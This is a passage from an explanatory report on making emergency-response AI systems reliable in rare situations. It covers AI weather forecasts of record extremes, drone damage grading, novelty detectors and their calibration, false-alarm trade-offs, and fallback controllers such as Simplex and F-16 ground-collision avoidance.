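The experiment covers one fairly early AI model and one type of weather, because training 25 models was expensive. It is also a harsh test, since it trains on nothing above Category 2 and tests on Category 5, whereas the next record storm may be only slightly stronger than the last one. But the design is easy to copy. A team with a model that ranks emergency calls can delete the most severe incidents from the training data, retrain the model and see how it ranks them, for far less than it costs to retrain a weather model.

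### Record-breaking weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examined forecasts of real record-breaking events. It compared AI models, including GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A record was any value beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for that place and calendar month. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, although one heatwave can count many times because it covers many places.

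Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES across all the weather of 2020, but HRES was more accurate for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the previous record, as if their forecasts were softly capped near it.

Two groups replied in October 2026 that the comparison was unfair. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI models of this type learn to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES simulates one possible outcome. Suppose the record is 40°C and the temperature is equally likely to reach 36°C or 42°C. The average is 39°C, so a perfect forecast of the average never predicts a record, even though the chance of one is 50%. HRES would predict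 42°C about half the time. If evaluators look only at days when the record was broken, HRES will seem better.

Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They repeated the comparison on events that both kinds of model had forecast to break a record, and HRES still performed better. They also expected newer AI models that forecast a range of outcomes to have similar problems, because those models learn from the same historical data.

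For heat, that expectation now looks wrong. Wessel and colleagues tested two such models, WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast, against the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the record was broken, 0 if not). For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score for heat records in 2022 was 24% better than the physics ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2.

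A simple statistical correction cut the physics ensemble's share of missed records to 9–16%, but the corrected version predicted records too often. The size of the AI models' lead also depends on which measurements are treated as the truth. The study's main dataset and ERA5 each contain more than 600,000 heat records for 2022, but they share only about 317,000. The AI models lost much of their advantage when judged against ERA5, and the physics ensemble did better on some scores. The AI models led again when judged against 5,778 weather stations, though about half of the station records were still hotter than anything in their forecasts. Anyone auditing emergency data should expect the same difficulty, because labels are often least certain for the rarest cases.

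*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI ensembles with the physics ensemble for 2022 to test whether the advantage lasts when the weather passes the old record by a wide margin. As the margin grew, the AI models' lead grew for heat, partly because the physics ensemble predicted extreme records too often, but shrank for wind. For cyclones, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, located storms better than the physics ensemble in about 90% of the 41 cyclones scored from 2025, but predicted peak winds that were too weak.

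These replies do not overturn the cyclone experiment. A heat record for one place and month is often an ordinary temperature somewhere else, so the training data may contain many similar days. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, removed strong tropical cyclones worldwide from the training data. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. Together, the studies suggest that newer AI models handle many local heat records well, but their behaviour in events stronger than any comparable event on Earth remains uncertain.

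### Damage assessment in the 2024 hurricanes

Weather models have decades of data in a consistent format, but models that assess damage from the air learn from images of past disasters and must work with whatever images are available after the next one. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports the first known operational use of machine learning to grade building damage from drone images. A Florida response team collected the images after Hurricane Debby, a Category 1 storm in August 2024, and Hurricane Helene, a Category 4 storm that September.

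The model graded 222 buildings after Debby and 193 after Helene, and gave lower damage grades after Debby, the weaker storm. This is weak evidence that it graded individual buildings correctly, because a rule based only on the storm's category would also have given lower grades after Debby.

The main difficulties came from the images. Their resolution ranged from 1.65 to 25.3 centimetres per pixel, which reduced the model's performance. A hole one metre wide in a roof spans about 60 pixels at the finest resolution and four at the coarsest. The map data also did not line up with the images, so the model could be grading the wrong patch of ground. This misalignment reduced performance by at least 39.1%, and correcting it by hand delayed the results.

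The same project's *Challenges and Research Directions* (2025) explains that agencies planned the flights for their own purposes, not for the model. Only one mission after Debby and two after Helene produced images the model could use. A team could collect thousands of examples of damaged roofs and still have poor coverage of the conditions in which the model will operate. The audit should list the kinds of damage as well as image resolution, viewing angle, map alignment and anything else that responders decide under pressure.

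During the same hurricanes, the team also used a model that marks damaged roads. *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025) reports that the model processed about three square miles in five minutes on a desktop computer. Responders inspected its damage warnings immediately but largely ignored its "clear" labels. They could tolerate false warnings far better than missed damage, so a single accuracy figure that weighs both errors equally would be a poor measure of the model's value.

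### Simulated failures

When real cases are scarce, a team can create them in simulation. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this for humanoid robots, which are prone to falling but too expensive to drop thousands of times. From tests on real hardware, the team identified six causes of falls: sensor noise, pushes, slips, trips, control delays and differences between the real robot and its model. They then simulated these causes, applying one to three at a time, and recorded 81,920 trajectories.

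They used the data to train a fall predictor, which runs while the robot walks, and a protective controller, which takes over when the predictor classifies a fall as unavoidable. The predictor gave about 0.4 seconds of warning in simulation. In that time the robot typically pulls in its legs, turns its body and keeps its head and hands off the ground.

In simulation, the protective controller reduced peak contact force by 68.3% compared with a robot that keeps trying to walk as it falls. That is the headline result, but a more realistic comparison is with "damping mode", in which the joints go soft and resist movement. Compared with damping mode, the simulated reduction in contact force is about 59%.

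On the real robot, the team measured impulse, which is force multiplied by the time it acts, and found a 22.1% reduction compared with damping mode. This result can't be compared with the 68.3% from the simulator, which refers to a different quantity and a different alternative. In simulation, impulse fell by about 18% compared with damping mode. The two impulse results match only roughly, because the team measured impulse over different lengths of time in the two settings, but the match suggests that the simulation was a reasonable guide for the kinds of falls tested.

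The method still depends on knowing why robots fall. The simulations cover six known causes and combinations of them, and a cause that never appeared in the hardware tests would be missing from all 81,920 trajectories. Meng and colleagues also say the system works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground. A rescue robot on rubble or stairs would need new simulations, and probably cameras to find edges.

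Simulation is therefore most useful when the team knows the cause of a failure and can model its physics, but has too few real examples. A large simulated dataset can still cover only a few causes of failure. A buyer should ask how many distinct causes it includes, where the list of causes came from and how the system performed on real failures that were not used to build the simulator.

### Synthetic storms and images

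Researchers can also create synthetic data by simulating a more extreme version of a real event. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used an optimisation method to make small changes to the weather conditions at the start of the forecast until the simulated storm turned west towards the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The simulated storm's lowest pressure was more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. They made similar storms from four other Atlantic hurricanes, and suggest training data as one of several uses.

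A storm made this way is only as believable as the model that simulates it. In their cyclone study, Sun and colleagues doubted that generative AI could supply the missing storms, because nobody had yet shown that it could produce physically realistic extremes beyond its training data. They thought storms from physics-based models were more promising, although fitting such a storm into realistic global weather is also a problem.

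The same concern applies to synthetic images. An image generator can add smoke to a thousand street scenes, but if its own data contain few real street fires, the smoke may look convincing yet scatter light incorrectly. A robotaxi's camera model could then learn to recognise the generator's smoke instead of real smoke. The team can train one model with the synthetic images and one without, then test both on real images from a fire that neither training set includes. If the synthetic images do not improve the results, the team should not count them as coverage.

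### Borrowing from similar events

The most encouraging result in the cyclone experiment came from removing strong Pacific storms from the data but keeping the Atlantic ones. The models still predicted pressures well below 970 hPa for many storms in the western Pacific. For three of the 13 Pacific storms, they did about as well as the models with full data.

Strong storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way, although the training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many of them, with equally low pressures. Those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from heat released by rising moist air. So a useful substitute for a missing event needs to share its mechanism, and similar readings on one measure, such as pressure, are not enough.

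Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, studied how the weather model GraphCast forecast Dubai's flood of April 2024. They report that rainfall around the city, averaged over a wide area, peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, while the highest value there in the model's training data was 33 mm. GraphCast still predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. Its training data contained storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with a similar structure and at least as much rain.

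To test whether GraphCast relied on those storms, the team capped their rainfall at 30 mm in the data, left Dubai's own history unchanged and trained the model further on the altered data. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm, but it still predicted the wind and pressure patterns correctly. The team calls this transfer of what the model learned from one place to another *translocation*, and found no evidence that the model had extrapolated from weaker local rain.

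The capping experiment is less conclusive than the cyclone one. Capping removes examples of heavy rain, but it also adds false examples in which powerful storms produce only 30 mm. These false examples could have damaged even a model that was able to extrapolate. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that retraining from scratch without the storms would be the unambiguous test, but it was too expensive.

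Transfer can also fall short when an event is within the range of the training data. GraphCast's training data included a comparable storm with 126 mm of rain in 12 hours. For the five heaviest storms of this type between 2020 and 2023, which brought at least 90 mm, its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. The team attributes part of this shortfall to smoothing, because such models learn broad patterns more easily than small, intense ones.

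For an emergency service, this means records from other places can be more useful than extra local records of mild incidents. A city that has never had a major flood might train its dispatch software on flood calls from cities that have. It should test this by leaving one city at a time out of the training data and measuring how well the software handles calls from that city's worst flood.

### Physical models

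The equations in a physics-based weather model describe how air moves in storms of any strength, including storms stronger than any on record. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend running physics-based and AI weather models side by side. A second AI model would be a weaker safeguard. The researchers found that AI models' forecasts of record-breaking events were correlated, and they suggest that shared training data may lead the models to make errors on the same events.

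Physics does not guarantee a better answer, as the record heat of 2022 showed, and adding physical rules to an AI model may not help much either. Sun and colleagues checked whether their cyclone forecasts kept the proper balance between wind and pressure. Near the centre of the storm, the models trained on full data broke this balance about as badly as the models trained without strong cyclones. The weak forecasts therefore seem to be due mainly to the storms missing from the training data rather than to the imbalance.

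Many emergency tasks also have no equations to use when data are scarce. Engineers can calculate a car's stopping distance on ice or whether a drone's battery will last the flight home, but not what a frightened caller will say. A team should use physics where it applies, but a good physical model of one part of a task should not make the team more confident about the rest.

### Broad pretraining

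Pretraining means training a large model on a broad collection of data before adapting it to a specific task. The hope is that a broad enough collection will contain something similar to almost any emergency.

Recent weather models support this idea. WeatherNext 2's developers trained it on decades of global weather data, then adapted it to the European Centre's more detailed data. It predicted record heat better than the physics-based ensemble. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a global model also trained on a cyclone database. Its forecasts of storm paths are as accurate as those the best global models make more than a day later, and it predicts intensity better than HAFS, a specialised physics-based hurricane model. It has run live since June 2025, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have adopted it.

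But we can't attribute the success of both models to broad data alone. Both also learned to forecast a range of outcomes, and WeatherNext Cyclones had extra data on the events it forecasts. The success of WeatherNext Cyclones supports collecting more records of rare events at least as strongly as it supports collecting broader data.

Pretraining can also pass on errors. FGN and GenCast were pretrained on ERA5, which underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. Chalumeau and colleagues found that, after further training on better data, both models still produced storm intensities close to those in ERA5. A damage model might likewise keep grading roofs the way it learned to from its original images, even after training on local ones.

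There is less evidence on whether the broadest models can predict events missing from all their data. Pedram Hassanzadeh, who worked on both the cyclone and Dubai studies, said in an announcement carried by Smart Cities Dive (2026) that AI weather models "struggle to produce events they've never seen before". The models his team examined included Microsoft's Aurora, a large pretrained model. The announcement is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment like the one on cyclones, and repeating that experiment on a model of Aurora's size would be very expensive.

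Broad pretraining also makes the audit harder, because a buyer often cannot find out what the model learned from. A test on a famous past flood shows little if pictures of that flood were in the training data. Even in weather forecasting, where archives are unusually open, Van Velthoven and colleagues found few sets of forecasts for a year later than every model's training period. A buyer should ask for the training data's end date and for results from later emergencies, and ask again whenever the supplier updates the model.

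## Detecting an unfamiliar situation in time

Even a careful audit leaves gaps in the data, so the system needs a way to detect during operation that its model may no longer be reliable. The novelty detector does this by scoring how unfamiliar a situation is.

Hodge and colleagues advise developers to write the detector's requirements before building it and to state them as numbers, such as a maximum rate of false alarms at a given rate of detection. Nobody can test a requirement for "a robust detector". For an emergency system, the requirement also needs a time limit. Suppose a fire hose comes into view 50 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h. If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 10 metres to stop, which leaves about three and a half seconds for the detector and the software that responds to it.

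### From score to alarm

Suppose a rescue robot's camera model was trained on images of intact corridors. The model turns each new image into a list of numbers called *features*, which summarise what is in the image. The detector scores how much these features differ from those of the training images and raises an alarm if the score is above the threshold.

The score can be the distance between a new image's features and their averages in the training images, measured in standard deviations. Suppose the model has only two features, which average 100 and 50 in the training images, with standard deviations of 10 and 5. A new image with values of 70 and 60 is three standard deviations from the average on the first feature and two on the second. If the features vary independently, the combined distance is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6, so a detector with a threshold of 3 raises an alarm. The *Mahalanobis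 distance* extends this calculation to many features that vary together.

Distance is one of several families of score:

| Score | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distance or density | How far the new features are from the training features, or how few training examples are nearby | Often slow on large or complex data; may assume the wrong shape for the data |
| Disagreement | How much several separately trained models differ on the same input | The models may share a gap in their data and agree on a wrong answer |
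| Reconstruction error | How badly a network that compresses and rebuilds familiar inputs rebuilds the new one | Less accurate near the edge of the familiar data |
| Predicted variance | How large an error the model predicts for its own output | The model learns to predict errors from the same limited data |

Hodge and colleagues consider the common measures of disagreement good enough for testing a model, but not for most safety-critical systems while they are running.

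To predict variance, the model needs a training loss that rewards honest error bars. If the correct value is *z*, the model's prediction is *ẑ* and its predicted variance is *v*, the loss is:

½ × [(z − ẑ)² / v + log v]

A larger *v* reduces the first term but increases the second. The loss is lowest when *v* equals the squared error, so a model that is typically wrong by 2 on some kind of input does best by predicting a variance of 4 for it. The model can learn this only for the kinds of input in its training data.

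Developers can build the detector into the main model or run it as a separate component. A built-in detector needs less computing but is less independent, because its quality depends on the model it is supposed to check. The review cites a comparison of five scores for image classifiers in which none was best on every dataset and model. The simplest score, the probability that the classifier gives to its top answer, did best overall.

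### Calibrating the threshold

A team can set the threshold by trial and error, but then it has no guarantee of how the detector will perform. *Conformal calibration* provides a guarantee from recorded cases. Suppose the team has *n* recorded failures. It calculates the novelty score of each and sets the threshold at the lowest, so the detector would have raised an alarm for all of them. It will miss the next failure only if that failure scores lower than all the others. If the next failure resembles the recorded ones, each of the *n* + 1 scores is equally likely to be the lowest. Therefore:

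chance of missing the next failure ≤ 1 / (n + 1)

An alarm system needs 19 recorded failures to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, and 99 to guarantee at most 1%. With five, the number of pedestrian collisions in Cruise's records, it could guarantee no better than 17% unless it raised an alarm every time.

The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of failures the team might have recorded. With a single set of 19, there is a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) that the true miss rate is above 10%. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms. If one of the recorded failures looked ordinary, the threshold will be so low that many ordinary situations exceed it.

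The next failure "resembles" the others if the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally probable. A fire in a flat is plausibly exchangeable with 99 earlier flat fires in the same city. A flood is not exchangeable with those fires, so the 1% does not apply to it, and recording another thousand fires would not change that. The guarantee therefore covers repeats of known emergencies but does not cover new kinds, which the team most wants to detect.

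Most robotics teams have few recorded failures, so they calibrate on successful runs. This limits false alarms but does not limit missed failures. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) describe FIPER, a failure predictor for robots that learn tasks by imitating people. They calibrated it on 50 successful runs for each of three simulated tasks and 10 for each of two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. Ten runs cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/11, or about 9%.

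FIPER compared three ways of setting the threshold. Its best-known figures come from the one with the best overall score, which the guarantee does not cover. That threshold caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successful runs. The main threshold that the guarantee does cover caught 72% of failures and flagged 16% of successful runs.

The team averaged its results over targets from 1% to 10%, so even 16% is higher than it was aiming for. This is probably because the tests included successful runs under altered conditions, such as blocks of a different size, which are not exchangeable with the calibration runs. The team also trained and calibrated the detector on the same runs, which the proof does not allow.

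It is easy to claim exchangeability without enough justification. In *InFeR*, Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025) describe a system that detects unfamiliar scenes for a robot navigating by camera and steers the robot away from them. They cut recorded drives into short segments for calibration and argue that the segments are exchangeable because each score uses only images from its own segment. But segments of one drive share the same building, route and lighting, so a hundred segments from five drives may provide little more information than five independent cases, just as dozens of calls from one storm amount to a single event.

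### When a detector can learn

A detector usually has to learn to recognize unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) worked out when this is possible. They call detection *learnable* if an algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the best available detector. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

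No algorithm can detect unfamiliar situations for every possible combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, because the same input could sometimes be either. For example, a grey, blurred image might show ordinary fog or smoke from a fire. The best response depends on how common fires are compared with fog, and training data without fires cannot show that.

Ruling out overlap is not always enough. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable when three conditions hold together:

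- the available detectors have limited complexity, in the technical sense of a finite VC dimension;
- there is no limit to how many inputs they can accept as familiar;
- for every input, at least one of the detectors would flag it.

When familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detectors built from fully connected neural networks can learn to tell them apart only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera meets that condition because it can produce only a finite number of different images. But even for greyscale images of 10 by 10 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, that number has 241 digits. The theorem describes what happens as data grow without limit, so it is of little use to a team with a few thousand images.

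The paper also shows that detection is learnable in some settings, for instance when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. It recommends designing different detectors for different settings rather than expecting one to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) again proves impossibility theorems and finds practical exceptions, using a definition of learnability that fits the field's common performance measures.

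Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee that a detector can learn to tell them apart, even if the number of examples needed may vary from case to case. They show that it can learn if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance from every familiar one. By accepting only inputs within that distance of a training example, the detector never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it accepts nearly all familiar ones as examples accumulate. It can also learn if the two groups do not overlap and the probability density of at least one of them changes smoothly.

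In an emergency, familiar conditions often turn into unfamiliar ones gradually. Haze thickens into smoke, and a puddle deepens until the road is flooded. A collapsed ceiling should be much easier for a detector to flag than the moment when standing water becomes too deep to drive through. For a danger that grows gradually, a direct measurement such as water depth is probably a better trigger than a novelty score.

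### Misses on new kinds of trouble

*PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse a detector performs on problems missing from its training. The paper's four-legged robot uses a depth camera to see the ground ahead. One network predicts terrain features from the images, along with a variance. A small second network, called the gate, uses both to classify the images as reliable or unreliable. When they are unreliable, the gate closes, and the robot ignores the camera and walks using only the sensors in its body and joints.

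The team trained the gate in simulation on three kinds of corrupted image: a fully blocked view, random noise and large rectangular patches. The team then tested it on those and on two new kinds, stripes and ellipses that resemble reflections.

| Corruption | Missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds used in training | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.999 |
| New kinds | 24.0% | 0.3% | 0.995 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen corrupted image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. It hardly changed, so the gate still ranked the new corruptions as more suspicious than clean images. But many of their scores weren't suspicious enough to cross a threshold that suited the old corruptions, so the miss rate rose almost eightfold. Papers on novelty detection often report AUROC as their main result, so a buyer should ask for the miss rate at the threshold the product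 will use.

The false-alarm rates are small, but they are measured per control step, and the robot takes 50 steps a second. At 0.4%, the gate would wrongly distrust a good image on about 12 steps a minute. The gate closes when the score for a clean image falls to 0.5 and reopens only when it reaches 0.8. This gap stops the gate from switching rapidly between open and closed, but makes some false alarms last longer.

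The team tested the real robot on flat ground and on stairs with six disturbances, including a covered lens, a flashlight and a waving mirror. The robot failed in seven of 180 trials. Five of the failures came in the ten trials where it had to move on stairs with artificially blurred images. A third of all the trials only required the robot to stay in place, which inflates the overall success rate.

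In simulation, the detector helped, but practice at walking without vision helped far more. Under strong corruption, the full system completed 95–100% of its attempts, depending on the terrain. A version without the gate and the variance completed 73–96%, and one that had never practised walking without vision completed none.

### Unfamiliar and harmful

A novelty score measures how much an input differs from the training data, not how dangerous the situation is. A street hung with festival decorations may be very unfamiliar but safe to drive along. An officer holding back traffic may look much like any pedestrian at a kerb, yet ignoring the officer could be dangerous. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "unfamiliar" as meaning "unsafe". They also describe a *feature gap*, in which two things differ greatly in meaning but barely differ in the shapes and textures a model responds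 to.

Developers use novelty as a proxy for danger because they have many recorded successes and few recorded failures, but it can be a poor proxy. In the FIPER study, one of the existing detectors that Römer and colleagues tested groups familiar observations into clusters and flags anything far from all of them. It flagged 76% of the runs in which the robot went on to succeed.

FIPER combines two scores to reduce this problem. To compute the first, a fixed network with random settings turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers on successful runs. The score is the difference between the two outputs. It tends to be large for unfamiliar observations because the second network was not trained on similar ones.

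The other score measures uncertainty about what to do next. The control software generates many possible actions for the same moment, and FIPER estimates how scattered they are using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the actions that fall into bin *i*. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side. If half the actions go left and half go right, they fill two bins and the entropy is 1 bit. If they spread evenly over eight bins, some of which lead into the obstacle, the entropy is 3 bits. Variance would be a worse measure because it can be high even when the robot has two clear, good routes on opposite sides of the obstacle.

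FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores are high. At the threshold used for the main results, letting either score trigger an alarm caught all the failures but flagged 95% of the successes, compared with 35% when both scores had to be high.

InFeR links novelty to the task in a different way. Its network compresses each image into a short list of values, each with a mean *μ* and a variance *σ²*. Training pulls these towards a standard bell curve, except where a difference helps to predict how a human driver would steer. The novelty score is the distance from that curve, known as the KL divergence:

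½ × Σ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

Because the network keeps mainly the information that matters for steering, an odd carpet should affect the score less than an obstacle. In one example, a detector trained only to rebuild images highlighted the texture of the floor, while InFeR highlighted a closed door in the robot's path. This is encouraging, but it is a single picture that the developers chose.

Neither approach removes the confusion completely. A model can be confident but wrong in an unfamiliar scene, and FIPER would then raise no alarm because the actions would not be scattered. For example, a robotaxi whose software treats a rolling police roadblock as ordinary slow traffic might plan to overtake without any sign of uncertainty.

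### Early enough to act

A detector that reacts to a single odd image is fast but raises many false alarms, so most designs combine scores over time. Römer and colleagues compared three options. Using only the latest score flagged most successful runs as failures and was only slightly faster. Summing all scores since the start was more accurate but slow, and it recognised failures largely because failed runs last longer. FIPER therefore sums the scores in a short sliding window.

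Its alarms came on average 30% of the way through the maximum length of the task, compared with 47% for the main threshold that the proof covers. In a task with a 20-second limit, that is 6 seconds rather than 9.4. The study measured when a task was going to fail but did not record when anyone could have been hurt, so it does not show whether the alarms would have come before any harm.

Wang and colleagues tested InFeR on a four-legged robot with two different navigation programs, running 20 trials for each type of failure. InFeR detected every blacked-out camera, blocked path and unreachable goal, though 20 detections out of 20 are consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 14%. It detected 90% of the obstacles that suddenly moved close to the robot, which leave the least time to react. Recovery took an average of about 2 seconds from the first alarm with one program and nearly 9 seconds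 with the other.

In a separate test on recorded drives, the team counted a failure as detected if InFeR flagged any image in the final two seconds. That may be reasonable for a robot at walking pace, but a car at 40 km/h covers 22 metres in that time.

### Rare events and common alarms

Suppose 1 situation in 1,000 is novel, and a detector flags 95% of novel situations but also wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. Out of 100,000 situations, it flags 95 of the 100 novel ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary ones. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are real.

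Detecting every novel situation would still leave the share of alarms that are genuine at 2% if the false alarm rate stayed the same. Cutting that rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise the share to 16%, so during ordinary operation most of the effort should go into reducing false alarms.

In a disaster, most situations may be novel, and the same detector behaves very differently:

| Share of situations that are novel | Alarms that are real | Situations without an alarm that are novel |
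|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.005% |
| 50% | 95% | 5% |
| 90% | 99% | 32% |

When 90% of situations are novel, nearly every alarm is correct, but the absence of an alarm is no longer good evidence that a situation is normal, because about a third of the situations without one are novel too. The true share could be higher, since a disaster is likely to include kinds of trouble that the detector handles badly. If its detection rate fell to 76%, as PROOF's did on new corruptions, about 70% of the situations without an alarm would be novel.

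A system can recognise this change from the number of alarms. On an ordinary day, 20 separate situations should produce about one alarm. Ten would be almost impossible by chance, unless they shared a cause such as a dirty lens. Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring for such shifts as well as for individual odd inputs. Once a shift is clear, the system should stop assuming that it can safely continue whenever the detector raises no alarm. Whether remote staff can answer so many alarms at once is a separate problem.

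Failures are usually more common in laboratory tests than in ordinary operation. Half of the 180 recorded drives in the InFeR test ended in a failure, so most alarms from even a mediocre detector would have been correct. FIPER's 35% false-alarm rate may be tolerable for a robot that often drops things, but if only one task in 1,000 failed, about one alarm in 385 would be real.

### What a false alarm costs

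None of the three robot studies measured the harm done by false alarms in a real emergency. A team can still estimate how much it can afford. If *p* is the probability that an alarm is real, responding to it does less expected harm than ignoring it when:

p × harm prevented > (1 − p) × harm caused by a needless response

On the ordinary day above, there are about 53 false alarms for each real one, so a response is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 53 times as much harm in a real case as it causes in a false one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that responding to a real alarm prevents 100 units of harm. If slowing down needlessly causes 1 unit of harm, the car should slow down at every alarm. If stopping needlessly in a traffic lane causes 10 units, because an ambulance may be behind, the car should not stop because of this alarm alone.

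This suggests using at least two thresholds, a low one for mild responses and a high one for responses that can do harm. The harm from a false alarm also varies between systems. A search drone that turns back needlessly loses a few minutes of searching, which may matter a lot to someone trapped. A defibrillator that wrongly treats a patient's heart rhythm as too unfamiliar to analyse could withhold a shock that would have saved the patient.

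False alarms also use up people's attention. A dispatcher who has checked 50 false alarms in a row will probably check the next one less carefully. The responders who used the road-damage model after the 2024 hurricanes inspected its warnings immediately, but damage was common, so a warning had a good chance of being right. They might well ignore its warnings in a quiet month.

Before connecting the detector to anything that can stop the machine, a team should measure the detector's false-alarm rate by running it during several weeks of ordinary work with its alarms disconnected.

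## Choosing and building the fallback

An alarm is useful only if the system can respond by doing something better. The *fallback* is the simpler behaviour the system switches to when its normal behaviour is no longer trustworthy. Even a fallback that works perfectly in tests is no use if it finishes too late, so choosing one starts with working out how much time is available.

### The timing condition

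The system has to detect the problem, switch to the fallback and complete the manoeuvre before the harm occurs:

detection time + switching time + manoeuvre time < time to harm

For a vehicle that has to stop, it is easier to work in metres. A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that needs 0.8 seconds to detect a hazard and switch to its fallback covers 0.8 × 20 = 16 metres before the brakes act. If it then brakes at 5 m/s², it needs another v²/(2b) = 400/10 = 40 metres to stop, where *v* is the speed and *b* the deceleration. The car therefore has to recognise the hazard at least 56 metres away.

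For braking, a condition in seconds is stricter than necessary. The whole response takes 4.8 seconds, including four seconds of braking, while a car that kept going at 20 m/s would cover the 56 metres in 2.8 seconds. The braking car still stops in time because slowing down delays the collision, but the condition in seconds would demand 96 metres. That condition is accurate when the manoeuvre does nothing to delay the harm, as when a robot has to leave a building before the roof comes down.

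If the car recognises the hazard at 40 metres instead of 56, it hits the hazard at about 12.6 m/s. The crash is still serious but has 60% less energy than one at full speed, so a late fallback can still be worth having. The car travels another 20 metres for each extra second before braking. It would travel 200 metres while waiting ten seconds for a remote adviser to answer, so it needs its own fallback even if it can contact a human.

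### Run-time assurance

A team also has to show that the fallback will start in time whatever the normal software does. This is very hard to prove by analysing a large learned controller. *Run-time assurance* avoids that analysis by letting a simple, verified monitor take control away from the complex, unverified controller.

The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller runs the system in normal operation. A simple controller performs less well, but engineers can analyse it fully. The monitor tracks the *recoverable set*, all the states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe, and switches to that controller before the system leaves the set. One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777. Its newer flight controller operates within limits that a secondary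 controller, based on the older 747's, can handle.

For the braking car, the simple controller is "brake at 5 m/s²", and a state is recoverable if the distance to the hazard, *d*, is at least v²/2b. The monitor has to allow for the delay *t* before the brakes act, so it switches before:

d < v × t + v²/2b

At 20 m/s the right-hand side is still 56 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car moves two metres between checks, so the monitor should switch at 58 metres.

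This calculation doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so a company can replace its driving model every month without repeating the proof, as long as the brakes, the delay and the monitor stay the same. But the proof depends on *d* and *v* being correct. If the cameras miss the hazard, the monitor won't switch to the brake controller, however well that controller has been verified.

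ASTM International, a standards body, turned the idea into an aviation standard, F3269. The 2017 version covered drones, and the 2021 version extended it to aircraft in general. The standard describes how to bound the behaviour of a complex function with a safety monitor, one or more recovery functions and a switch between them.

The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on F-16 fighters is probably the best-known example in service. It keeps predicting the path of a recovery manoeuvre and comparing that path with a terrain map. When the last chance to recover is about to pass, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The designers put their requirements in order of priority:

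1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

The system is built to prevent collisions but ranks that goal last, because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would switch it off if it kept interrupting them. This order also rules out a recovery that creates a new danger, as Cruise's pull-over did. A report for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, concludes that small aircraft could use a version of the system with the certified autopilots they already have.

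### Reacting and planning ahead

If a system responds only after its monitor detects a hazard, there may be no good response left. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews two kinds of methods. *Reactive* methods, such as Simplex, respond once the system has identified a hazard. *Proactive* methods prepare for several possible futures while it is still unclear which one will happen.

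The review defines an *inevitable failure set* as the states from which no available action can prevent failure. All other states form the largest possible recoverable set. If the machine is already in the inevitable failure set when a hazard first becomes apparent, a reactive method fails however quickly it switches to a fallback.

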